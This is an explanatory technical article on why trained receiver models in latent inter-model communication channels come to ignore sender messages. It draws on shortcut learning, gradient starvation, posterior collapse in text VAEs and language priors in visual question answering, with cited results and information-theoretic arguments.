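# When a receiving model ignores the message: shortcut learning in trained communication channels

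## What does it mean for a model to ignore a message it was trained to read?

Language models can work on a task in pairs or larger teams, where one model produces a message that another reads before it answers. The message is usually text. In latent communication, the first model instead sends arrays of numbers from its internal computation, without converting them into words.

The sender is the model that produces the message, and the receiver is the model that gets it and answers. The receiver also has a prompt, which contains the task, its instructions and any context, and which it would see even without a message. One model can rarely use another's internal states directly, so many systems add an adapter, a small trained component that converts the sender's states into something the receiver can process. Developers train the adapter, and sometimes the receiver with it, on tasks with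 known answers. The sender produces a message, the adapter converts it, the receiver assigns a probability to the known answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

That procedure does not check where the answer came from. If the prompt alone supports a decent guess, training can produce a receiver that gives the same output with or without the message. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* that this happened when they trained their system, Interlat, without a loss term meant to prevent it. The receiver is a function of the prompt and the message, and "ignoring" the message means that its output does not vary with the message, not that it decides to disregard it.

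### What the sender passes on and where it enters

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer's output for a token is called a hidden state. Inside each layer, the attention mechanism computes a key and a value for every token. The model compares later tokens with the keys to determine how much of each value to use, and it stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen representative works, sorts most latent channels by which of these quantities they transmit.

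The smallest message is a soft embedding. A model writing text picks one token and discards the rest of its probability distribution. CIPHER instead sends the average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. A sender that splits its probability between "kitchen" and "bathroom" therefore transmits a vector between their embeddings. Interlat sends hidden states. The sender writes a plan for the task, and the message is the sequence of last-layer states from which it predicted each token of that plan. LatentMAS, KVComm and Cache-to-Cache (C2C) send key-value caches, which are the largest messages because they hold entries for every token at many or all layers.

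Methods also differ in how the message enters the receiver. CIPHER and Interlat place it among the input embeddings, where the receiver processes it from the first layer up as though it were more text. LatentMAS and KVComm prepend the sender's cache to the receiver's own, so the receiver can attend to the sender's context as if it had read it. C2C merges the two caches with a learned fuser. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the message in a separate memory, which the receiver reads through an extra attention branch with a trainable gate. The gate starts at zero, so the receiver ignores every message until training opens the gate. *J-Comm* (2026) supplies vectors to the receiver's input and further messages to its intermediate layers.

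Some of these channels need no training. In LatentMAS, for example, the sender and receiver are copies of one model, so the cache already has the right format. Interlat trains both the receiver and its adapter, while *Draft-KV* keeps both language models frozen and trains only the interface. The receiver can therefore ignore a message because of its own weights or because of the component that feeds it.

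The usual argument for these channels is their capacity. Liu estimates that a single token holds roughly 15 bits and the raw numbers of one hidden state hold more than 40,000. These figures are upper limits on how much the sender could pass to the receiver, which may still ignore all of it.

### Shortcut learning with two inputs

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the pictures by position, so it scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes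 were in different positions.

Of the decision rules that fit the training data, only some also fit new test data drawn in the same way, and fewer still keep working when the data change systematically. A shortcut is a rule that fits the ordinary test data but fails when the data change systematically, so a held-out test set drawn in the same way as the training data cannot reveal it, however large the set is.

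For a receiver, the intended rule combines the prompt with the message, and the shortcut uses the prompt alone. Write $x$ for the prompt, $m$ for the message and $y$ for the output. The receiver ignores its messages if, for every message the sender might produce,

$$p(y \mid x, m) = p(y \mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the receiver's output distribution with no message. The ordinary test fails here for the same reason as with the stars: the prompts in the test set predict the answers just as well as they did in training.

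Relying on the prompt is also a shortcut, but a less accurate one than using position to tell stars from moons. Position separated the two perfectly, whereas a prompt usually leaves some answers open, so a receiver that relies on the prompt loses some accuracy even during training.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule depends on the people who built the system. They also advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. In latent communication, that ability would be drawing on another model's reasoning. The simpler explanation is that training a few million extra parameters on the task made the receiver better at it.

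### Four cases behind one accuracy figure

Suppose a sender has the location of every object in a four-room flat. The receiver steers a household robot, and its prompt is "bring the mug". In both training and testing, the mug is in the kitchen in 70% of episodes and is equally likely to be in any of the other three rooms in the rest. The receiver scores a point if the robot goes to the right room first.

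A matched message is the one the sender produced for the current episode. A mismatched message is just as well formed but comes from a different episode, and in this example that is always an episode where the mug was in another room. The accuracies below are invented. The last column shows whether a separate classifier, trained to recover the room from the message, could do so.

| Case | Matched (%) | Mismatched (%) | No message (%) | Room recoverable? |
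|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty message | 70 | 70 | 70 | No |
| Indifferent receiver | 70 | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Reaction to presence only | 70 | 70 | 50 | Either |
| Use of content | 70 | 10 | 50 | Yes |

A paper that gave only the matched score could not tell any of these receivers apart.

An empty message doesn't contain the location, perhaps because the sender's states did not encode it or because the adapter removed it. The receiver goes to the kitchen every time and scores 70%. Real channels can gradually lose information in this way. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the states that LatentMAS senders accumulate over repeated latent steps. Some information about a question's subject area survived, but finer distinctions faded faster.

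The indifferent receiver produces exactly the same accuracies as the receiver of empty messages, even though its message contains information about the room. Comparing scores therefore cannot distinguish the two, and someone has to examine the message. Even then, Yang and colleagues caution that the receiver may be unable to use information that an independent classifier can extract. The sender's states may arrive in a form unlike anything the receiver normally processes, or the receiver may have learned weights that give them no influence. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) adopts two terms for this distinction from earlier work on communicating agents. Positive signalling means that the message carries information about what the sender saw or intends, and positive listening means that the receiver's behaviour changes when the message changes. The indifferent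 receiver is a case of positive signalling without positive listening.

Reaction to presence is easy to mistake for reading the message, because performance drops 20 points when the message is removed. But any message has the same effect, and the receiver goes to the kitchen whatever the sender sent. $p(y \mid x, m)$ equals $p(y \mid x, m')$ for any two messages, while both differ from $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution without a message. This behavior can arise when every training episode includes a message. The adapter's output becomes a fixed prefix that puts the receiver into the right mode, and without it the robot stalls in the hallway.

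Wu and colleagues found this pattern in the released version of C2C. With a small Qwen2.5 model as sender and a small Qwen3 model as receiver, communication raised accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, by 12.29 points over no message. They call this the system gain. Replacing each message with one from an unrelated question raised accuracy by another 0.47 points, so the pairing gain, which is matched accuracy minus mismatched accuracy, was −0.47. They also averaged the fuser's output over many mismatched messages, leaving only the part that depends on the receiver, and this kept 96% of the matched accuracy.

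In the last row, the receiver does use the message's content, though imperfectly. It goes to the room encoded in the message 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, so with a wrong message it is right in only 10% of episodes. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) report a real example in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. They split the evidence for science questions between two models and trained an adapter to pass a compact message between them. The receiver scored 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the matched one and 46.8% with a mismatched one. Being misled this badly is undesirable, but it is hard to explain unless the receiver depends on what the message contains.

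Real systems mix these cases. Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS messages with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The messages caused a 6.17-point loss, which also occurred with mismatched messages, and a 5.17-point gain, which occurred only with matched ones. Because these effects nearly cancel, the overall effect of −1.00 points looks as if the model ignored the messages.

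Unchanged accuracy can also hide answers changing in both directions. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a receiver answer medical exam questions, then answer them again with or without a message. With messages adapted from LatentMAS, estimated accuracy was 69.9%, against 70.3% without. But when the receiver had started wrong and the sender was right, the message raised the share of corrected answers from 7% to 70%. When the receiver had started right and the sender was wrong, the message lowered the share that stayed right from 98% to 33%. The message therefore strongly affected the receiver's answers, though overall accuracy barely changed. The definition of ignoring compares output distributions, and equal accuracy is weak evidence that the distributions are equal.

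The no-message column also needs care, because removing a message is easily confused with removing the whole team. Yang and colleagues found that LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B scored 90.07% on GSM8K, compared with 87.79% for a single model. When they kept the upstream agents' prompts and left out only the latent messages, the score was 90.67%, so the advantage over the single model came from the extra prompt text.

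### Learned neglect and redundancy

Suppose now that the prompt reads "bring the mug from the kitchen". A message that encodes the kitchen is redundant because, given the prompt, the correct answer no longer depends on the message. This redundancy is a property of the task, and a receiver that goes to the kitchen regardless of the message is not making an error. In learned neglect, which is a property of a trained model, the correct answer does depend on the message, but training has produced a receiver or an adapter through which the message has no effect. Redundancy and learned neglect can give identical benchmark scores.

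In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) varied whether the receiver needed the sender. They studied LatentMAS, whose relay has no trained part that could have learned to suppress anything. They first used GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the receiver can often solve the problem from the prompt. When they replaced matched caches with mismatched ones across three sizes of Qwen3, they could bound the difference in accuracy to within 2.8 points in either direction.

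They then built a task the receiver could not solve alone. The sender was given four freshly generated pairings of nonsense strings, and the receiver got only a question about which of four names went with a given string. With the matched cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache built from pairings that could not answer the question, it got 23% to 25%, about chance for four options. When the cache came from another example, about 64% of its answers followed that example's pairings. The relay therefore works, and the receiver relies on it when the prompt lacks the information needed to answer, so the null result on ordinary benchmarks was due to the benchmarks.

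A receiver can still be sensitive to the channel when the message is redundant. On medical questions, Cheng and colleagues found that filling the LatentMAS cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using a mismatched cache lowered it by 0.4. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but almost any would do. A presence effect can therefore arise without training the channel.

In the same kind of test, by contrast, C2C's released projector showed no detectable transfer of example-specific content, even when the receiver needed the sender's private facts, so redundancy cannot be the reason. The receiver may have learned to ignore the message, or the projector may never have learned to carry arbitrary strings, in which case there was nothing to ignore. Distinguishing these explanations would require examining what information survives in the projected cache.

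## Why does training teach the receiver to rely on the prompt?

Training adjusts a receiver's weights to lower a loss, so it rewards reading the message only if that lowers the loss below what the receiver can reach with the prompt alone. The extra reduction is often small. The receiver also has to learn to read the message, whereas it can read the prompt from the start.

### How much loss a message can remove

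Language models usually train with a cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11 nats.

Treat the prompt $X$, the message $M$ and the correct answer $Y$ as random variables. A receiver that sees only the prompt does best, on average, by giving each answer its true probability given that prompt. Its expected loss is then $H(Y \mid X)$, the entropy of the answer given the prompt. If it also sees the message, the lowest possible expected loss is $H(Y \mid X, M)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

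$$I(Y;M \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, M).$$

This is the most that a message can lower the expected loss of an ideal receiver, one that can compute any function of its inputs. It is at most $H(Y \mid X)$, with equality only when the prompt and message together determine the answer.

Take a question with four options. If the prompt gives no clue, the entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats. If the prompt already supports a probability of 90% on the right option, with the remaining 10% shared equally among the others, the entropy is

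$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln(0.1/3) = 0.435 \text{ nats}.$$

The table shows the same calculation for other prompts. The 70% row is for the household robot whose mug is usually in the kitchen. The last two columns apply when the message determines the answer and only one of the answer's 50 tokens depends on the message.

| Probability of the likeliest option, given the prompt | Most a message can save (nats) | The same, per token of the answer | Accuracy lost by ignoring the message (points) |
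|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.386 | 0.028 | 75 |
| 70% | 0.940 | 0.019 | 30 |
| 90% | 0.435 | 0.009 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.067 | 0.001 | 1 |

The per-token figures matter because training losses commonly average over the tokens of an answer, as the loss for *Draft-KV* does. Dividing by 50 does not change which receiver has the lowest loss, and common optimisers rescale gradients, so a small per-token figure does not in itself stop the receiver from learning to use the message. But the other 49 tokens also produce gradients. Early in training, the receiver can lower its loss by learning the format of the answers, their usual wording and whatever clues the prompt contains, and these improvements can be much larger than the one available from the message.

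The message can also matter a great deal on a few prompts even when its average value is small. Suppose 90% of prompts settle the answer and the other 10% leave all four options equally likely. The message is worth only 0.139 nats on average, but 1.386 nats on those 10%. A receiver that ignores it loses 7.5 percentage points of accuracy overall.

### How the receiver loses the chance to learn

The arithmetic so far describes the best possible receivers, but which receiver training produces depends partly on the starting point. A pretrained receiver can read the prompt from the first training step. The adapter usually starts with random weights, so its output is close to noise for the receiver, even if the sender's states contain the answer.

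Du and colleagues report that learning to interpret the sender's states from scratch is unstable, so while training Interlat they replaced part of the message, at random rates, with ordinary token embeddings from the sender's written plan. Without these replacements, the receiver completed 33.10% of household tasks of the kind it had trained on, compared with 70.48% for the full system and 62.14% for a variant with no communication. An unreadable message can do more harm than no message. The run without replacements kept the loss term that discourages the receiver from ignoring messages, which may be why the receiver did not learn to ignore them.

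Without such a term, shutting it out lowers the loss immediately. Suppose the channel adds $g\,n$ to the receiver's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities. Here $n$ is the adapter's contribution and $g$ is the strength of the channel. As long as $n$ averages zero and is unrelated to the answer, any nonzero $g$ raises the expected loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. With two options, one of which the receiver gives probability $p$, the increase for small $g$ is approximately

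$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,g^2\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the difference between the two logits. Gradient descent therefore reduces $g$, and it can do so without learning anything about the sender.

Reducing $g$ also slows the adapter's learning, because the chain rule multiplies every gradient that reaches the adapter by $g$. Wu and colleagues' *Draft-KV* starts with its gates at zero. They note that the projections then receive no gradient through the channel, although the gates do. The gates can still open, because a random projection of informative states will usually correlate a little with the answers. For the same reason, an ordinary adapter's output is not pure noise, so $g$ need not fall all the way to zero. The result depends on whether the adapter's output becomes readable before the receiver has learned to do without it.

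Meanwhile, the error available to train the adapter shrinks. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct option's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is now the probability of that option. This error is 0.75 when four options are equally likely. It falls to 0.10 once the receiver has learned to use a clue in the prompt and gives the correct option 90% probability. The adapter's gradient contains this error as a factor, so it shrinks to less than a seventh of its original size on the nine examples in ten where the clue is right. On the tenth, where the clue points to a wrong option, the error is about 0.97 and the pressure to use the message is strong.

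Memorisation can also remove the pressure to use the message. If each prompt occurs only once in the training set, it identifies its answer there, even if the answer to a new example with the same clues would be uncertain. The entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ measured on the training set is therefore zero. A large enough receiver can memorise the exceptions, leaving no error for the adapter to learn from.

This kind of interference between features is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated it with two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, a small network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. They then shifted the points slightly so that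 the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a narrow margin. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not bring the curved boundary back.

They also proved a version of the effect. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features in the training data, with $s_1 > s_2$, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. Under their assumptions,

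$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0,$$

so strengthening the dominant feature weakens the response to the other. The proof covers two-way classification with two coupled features, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights. A pretrained transformer with an adapter doesn't meet those conditions, so the theorem supports the explanation only by analogy.

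Their experiment with coloured digits comes closer to testing the mechanism. The network had to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. When Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large logits, accuracy rose to 68.4%, although they used the test condition to tune the penalty. The penalised network had still learned the colour cue, since both networks scored 9.4% on blank coloured images. But the penalty kept it from becoming fully confident on colour alone, and it learned the shapes as well. This is what one would expect if a network that is already confident from a shortcut has little error left from which to learn the other feature.

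### Evidence from models with two inputs

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, studied the same problem in image and video classifiers with two separate inputs. They hypothesized that a network comes to rely on the input it learns from faster and then stops learning from the other. They measured reliance by comparing a network's accuracy with both inputs to its accuracy after replacing one input's contribution with an average. For a hand-gesture classifier, adding depth images to colour video accounted for 63% of the accuracy, while adding colour video to depth images accounted for 1%.

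In one of their datasets, each example paired a grey digit with a coloured image whose colour predicted the digit well in training but poorly afterwards. A network given only the grey images reached 99.14% accuracy, but with both inputs it reached 45.26%, close to the 41% available from colour alone. The researchers then changed the training procedure to speed up learning from whichever input had fallen behind, and accuracy with both inputs rose to 91.01%. The data and architecture therefore allowed a much better solution than ordinary training produced.

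In a control experiment, networks received two copies of the same input, and the average imbalance between them was about zero. When the inputs differed, the networks consistently relied more on one. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, increased the imbalance. The imbalance did much less damage where both inputs were reliable. On a dataset of 3D objects, with front and rear views as the two inputs, rebalancing raised accuracy only from 90.09% to 91.37%. These were convolutional networks rather than language models, and each input had its own branch and loss, so they may learn differently from a receiver.

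Vision-language models are a closer parallel, since many of them attach an image encoder to a pretrained language model through a small learned interface. *When Language Overrules* (2025) cites an explanation for their reliance on text: the language model has trained on trillions of tokens and the encoder on far less data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of such a head start by adding image data at different points in training. Adding it late led to "vision laziness", in which training changes the vision components less and the model relies on what it already knows from language.

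Redundant data may add to the problem. *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs* (2025) points out that many training samples repeat the same information in the text and the image. In its preliminary results, the gap between text-based and image-based performance widens during standard training, though the repetition is only a hypothesized cause. *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (2026) cites a finding that gradients for language tokens are about ten times those for vision tokens. This difference is harder to interpret, because a small gradient can mean either that an input gets too little training signal or that the model already uses it well.

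Removing examples that the model can already guess does not prevent it from learning to guess during training. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, built multiple-choice questions about short video clips. They asked the untrained model each question three times without the video, shuffling the options, and discarded any question it got right every time. Its accuracy without video on the remaining test questions was 19.3%. After fine-tuning on videos and questions filtered in the same way, its accuracy without video was 49.8%. The increase appeared by the end of the first epoch and with only 1,000 training examples, and all seven models tested gained at least 20 percentage points. For latent communication, this means that the receiver's score from the prompt alone can be far lower before training than after it.

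Training can also teach a model to ignore text in favor of another input. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Each instruction covers a whole sequence of images and actions, so the instructions vary far less than the images, and policies learn to act on the images alone. Two existing policies, OpenVLA and π0, failed every trial when the researchers moved the objects around or named a different object in the instruction. Models apparently learn to rely on whichever input makes the output easiest to predict in the training data.

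A receiver that learns the prompt's clues first can still learn to read messages, provided that it has not also memorised the exceptions. *APT* first trained the component that generates actions on images without instructions, then added language. Training the whole policy in the second stage gave 84% success with unfamiliar objects, compared with 56% without the first stage. This may be because, once the policy has learned everything the images can predict, the remaining error depends mostly on the instruction. A component that already produces sensible movements may also send less noisy gradients to the rest of the model.

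### What teacher forcing adds

Reference answers are often long, and a receiver usually trains on them with teacher forcing. At each position, it predicts the next token with all the earlier reference tokens in view. Interlat's task loss and all three training stages of *Draft-KV* work this way. The information in the message then divides across the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$I(Y;M \mid X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Y_t;M \mid X,Y_{<t}),$$

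where $Y_{<t}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $t$.

Suppose the robot's reference answer is "The mug is in the bathroom. Go to the bathroom and look on the shelf." At the first "bathroom", the message can lower the loss by up to 0.940 nats. At the second, it can't lower the loss at all, because the preceding text already names the room. The sum is the same as before, so teacher forcing doesn't reduce the total incentive to read the message, but it concentrates that incentive in a few positions. The other positions train the receiver to continue a text that already contains the answer, which a pretrained language model is very good at.

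A written chain of reasoning can have the same effect on a larger scale. If the reference answer works through a problem before giving the result, the receiver may be able to predict the result from the preceding lines without the message. The message then matters mainly at the first step that the prompt does not determine. If the reference answer were just the word "bathroom", the whole 0.940 nats would fall on that one token.

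Teacher forcing also hides the consequences of a wrong guess. In training, a receiver that expects "kitchen" when the correct word is "bathroom" has a high loss on that token, but it is then given "bathroom" and can easily predict the remaining tokens. In use, the receiver writes "kitchen" and continues from its own mistake. A receiver that ignores its messages sends the robot to the wrong room in 30% of episodes, but each of those episodes adds only one badly predicted token to the training loss.

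This account of teacher forcing is derived from the loss, not from experiments. Teacher forcing does not always cause the receiver to ignore the message. *Draft-KV* trained only on teacher-forced losses, and its pairing gain on MMLU-Redux was 28.23 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter sender.

### When ignoring the message is optimal

A receiver that ignores its messages may be behaving correctly. If a message is redundant, meaning $I(Y;M \mid X) = 0$, an ideal receiver gains nothing from it, and a real one may lose accuracy by reacting to irrelevant variation. A similar argument applies to *posterior collapse*, in which a text-generating model learns to ignore a latent variable intended to guide it. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise accept that gradient starvation can help, because leaving weaker features unlearned may protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable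 in use as in training.

A message with zero conditional mutual information can still help some receivers. In many benchmarks, the sender and receiver see the same question. If the sender writes its draft by always choosing the most likely token, the message is a fixed function of that question, so $I(Y;M \mid X)$ is exactly zero. An ideal receiver could work out the same thing itself. But when Wu and colleagues used *Draft-KV* to connect an eight-billion-parameter sender to a half-billion-parameter receiver, the message supplied computation that the receiver could not do, and accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 37.45% to 78.04%. With mismatched messages, accuracy was 36.40%.

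For a real receiver, then, the bound must use the lowest losses that receiver can reach with and without the message, instead of entropies. The message's content also matters. *Draft-KV* replaced the sender's states from drafting an answer with its states from reading a question that the receiver already had. The pairing gain then fell to 0.09 points on the same benchmark with the 1.7-billion-parameter sender.

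A similar objection applies when the message is informative but the prompt also helps. Shin and colleagues point out that a good statistical model should combine prior expectations with evidence, so a rise in accuracy without video is not necessarily a defect. After fine-tuning, their model's accuracy with video rose from 49.1% to 89.6% on questions like those in training. The gap between its accuracy with and without video widened from 29.8 to 39.8 points, so the model gained more from the video even though it also got better at guessing without it.

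On a different set of video questions, accuracy with video stayed at 61.1% while accuracy without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. Here the stronger prior did not raise total accuracy, but replaced part of the video's contribution. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning while blocking weight changes along directions that text-only inputs occupy in the model's activations. Accuracy on the original kind of question improved by nearly as much, while accuracy without video rose much less, so the shortcut had not been necessary for the improvement.

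Training can therefore fail to teach a model to use an input even when that input would help. Timing also seems to matter. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) followed models during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The researchers altered videos in ways that should change the correct answer and measured how often the models' answers stayed the same. A penalty for ignoring the video suppressed the shortcut when applied before the shortcut appeared, but was much less effective once the shortcut was established. This suggests that the outcome depends on more than the training objective.

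A receiver that ignores messages partway through training can still learn to use them later. Interlat's receiver effectively did not distinguish matched from mismatched messages for about 2,000 steps, then began to respond to their content. A loss term rewarded the distinction throughout.

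## Where else do trained models ignore a second input?

Researchers saw trained models ignore a second input years before language models exchanged internal states. It happened in text generators built around a compressed code, in systems that answer questions about images, and in translation systems that receive a picture along with the sentence. In each case, the model could learn more easily from text than from the input it neglected. Researchers tried remedies that developers of message channels might borrow.

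### Posterior collapse in text generators

In a variational autoencoder (VAE) for text, the encoder is like a sender and the decoder is like a receiver. The encoder reads a sentence and outputs a probability distribution over vectors. The system draws one vector from it, the latent code, and the decoder tries to reproduce the sentence. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built both parts from LSTMs, a recurrent architecture that preceded transformers. Their decoder predicted each word from the code, which serves as the message, and from the correct preceding words, which are the easier input.

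Write $w$ for the sentence and $z$ for the code. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid w)}[\log p(w\mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid w)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the KL term, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this sentence lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$ that is the same for every sentence. It keeps the encoder from storing each sentence as an isolated point, so that a vector drawn from the prior also decodes into plausible text. But it also puts a price on information. Averaged over sentences, the KL term equals

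$$I_q(w;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $I_q$ is the information that the code carries about the sentence and $q(z)$ is the overall distribution of codes. One nat of information therefore costs at least one nat, and it can save an ideal decoder at most one nat of reconstruction loss. A decoder that could model sentences perfectly from the preceding words would never come out ahead by using the code.

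Real decoders are imperfect, so a code could still help them. Yet in most of Bowman and colleagues' runs the KL term fell to zero, so the encoder produced the same distribution for every sentence and the message carried no information. They attribute this *posterior collapse* partly to the noise that random sampling adds to the code. The decoder first learns to ignore the noisy code and improves by using the preceding words, and after that almost no gradient reaches the encoder. An untrained adapter can lose its training signal in much the same way.

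They tried two remedies. *KL annealing* starts the weight of the KL term at zero and gradually raises it to one during training, so passing information to the decoder carries no penalty at first and the decoder has a chance to learn to use it. *Word dropout* replaces a random share of the preceding words with a generic "unknown" token during training, which weakens the decoder's easier input.

On the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, a language model with no latent code had a test loss of 100 nats per sentence. The VAE with these remedies had a loss of 101, of which 2 were the KL term. The code therefore improved reconstruction by one nat but added two to the loss through the KL term. When the researchers hid all the preceding words, the language model's loss rose to 135 and the VAE's to 125, with a KL term of 15. The decoder now relied much more on the code, but the VAE modelled text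 far worse than an ordinary language model that could see the preceding words.

Annealing does not always prevent collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) found that annealed VAEs still ended with a KL term of zero on two larger corpora, from Yahoo and Yelp. The paper attributed this to the decoder beginning to make its output depend on the code before the encoder has learned to produce codes that fit. The objective penalises the mismatch, and the easiest way to remove it is for the decoder to stop depending on the code. In a plot of 500 examples during training on a small synthetic dataset, the decoder's side moved away from the prior while the encoder's side stayed put, and then the decoder's side drifted back.

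Their remedy was to update the encoder repeatedly before each update of the decoder, until the information in the code stopped rising. Ordinary training then followed, usually within five epochs. On the Yahoo corpus, the KL term settled at 5.6 nats and the loss fell from 329.0 to 328.2, compared with 328.0 for a language model with no code. Adding annealing lowered the loss to 326.7, better than the language model's. Training took 2.2 times as long on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) criticizes the added training time and changes the encoder instead, with almost no loss of training speed.

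Simply lowering the penalty on information worked less well. When He and colleagues fixed the weight of the KL term at 0.2, the term rose to 19.1 nats on Yahoo, but the loss was 332.2, worse than with no code. They also found that during annealing the KL term could be large while the information in the code stayed small, because the encoder had moved its codes away from the prior in roughly the same way for every sentence. A message can likewise be far from zero, and even affect the receiver, without carrying information about the particular example.

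### Answering questions about images without the image

In visual question answering (VQA), a model gets an image and a question about it. The people who wrote the questions for the original VQA dataset could see the images, and they tended to ask about things in them. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". A model that saw only the question scored 48.21% overall, while a similar model that also saw the image scored 54.40%.

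They tried to remove these *language priors* by changing the data. For each question, workers saw 24 images similar to the original and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image must give both images the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong. But workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of the pairs the majority answer was the same for both images.

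Training on the new dataset, VQA v2, made models use the image somewhat more. On balanced test data, the model given the image beat the question-only model by 6.2 points after training on the original data, 7.8 after training on the same amount of balanced data, and 8.6 after training on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large. A stronger model that used attention gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of pairs after the original training and in 49.4% after balanced training. Even after balanced training, it answered correctly for both images in only 17.7% of pairs.

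Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, instead made the priors learned in training misleading at test time. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then assigned each group entirely to training or entirely to testing. If "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" went into training, none appeared in the test. A widely used attention model scored 24.96% on the resulting split, VQA-CP v2, compared with 52.02% on ordinary VQA v2. The question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.01% to 15.95%.

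The two sets of figures come from separately trained models. Regrouping the questions also breaks up the balanced pairs, so the training split of VQA-CP has stronger priors than VQA v2. The drop therefore shows how heavily models rely on priors when the training data contains strong ones, rather than how much a model trained on VQA v2 relied on them.

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, penalised the shortcut itself. They attached a small question-only network to the main model's internal representation of the question. This network learned to predict the answer as well as it could, while the main model's question encoder received the reverse of its gradient and so learned to make the prediction harder. With $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the main model minimised

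$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{question only}}.$$

A further term rewarded the model for becoming more certain once it had the image. Together the two terms raised the attention model's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 24.96% to 33.29%. A stronger model's accuracy rose only from 39.74% to 41.17%. That small overall gain combined a rise from 42.27% to 65.49% on yes/no questions with a fall from 46.05% to 35.48% on questions with open answers, such as objects and colours.

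*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) gives a reason to distrust the yes/no gain. In VQA-CP, the common answers in training are roughly the rare ones in the test, so a model can score well by avoiding common training answers. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that used only a question's opening words, not the image, and guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions, above every published method they compared. Most of those methods also had settings chosen using the test set, so they could have been unintentionally fitted to this reversal.

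The same researchers tested a penalty similar to comparing matched and mismatched messages. They paired each question with an image from another question in the same training batch and penalised the model for giving the correct answer a high probability. With a large weight on the penalty, accuracy on the VQA-CP test rose from 38.82% to 55.37%, but accuracy on held-out questions with the training priors fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. With a smaller weight, open-answer accuracy rose by 2.0 points on the test and fell by 2.3 on the held-out questions. Teney and colleagues thought the second result might be a real improvement, but they chose the weight using the test set, a practice they were criticising, so I would not rely much on that result alone.

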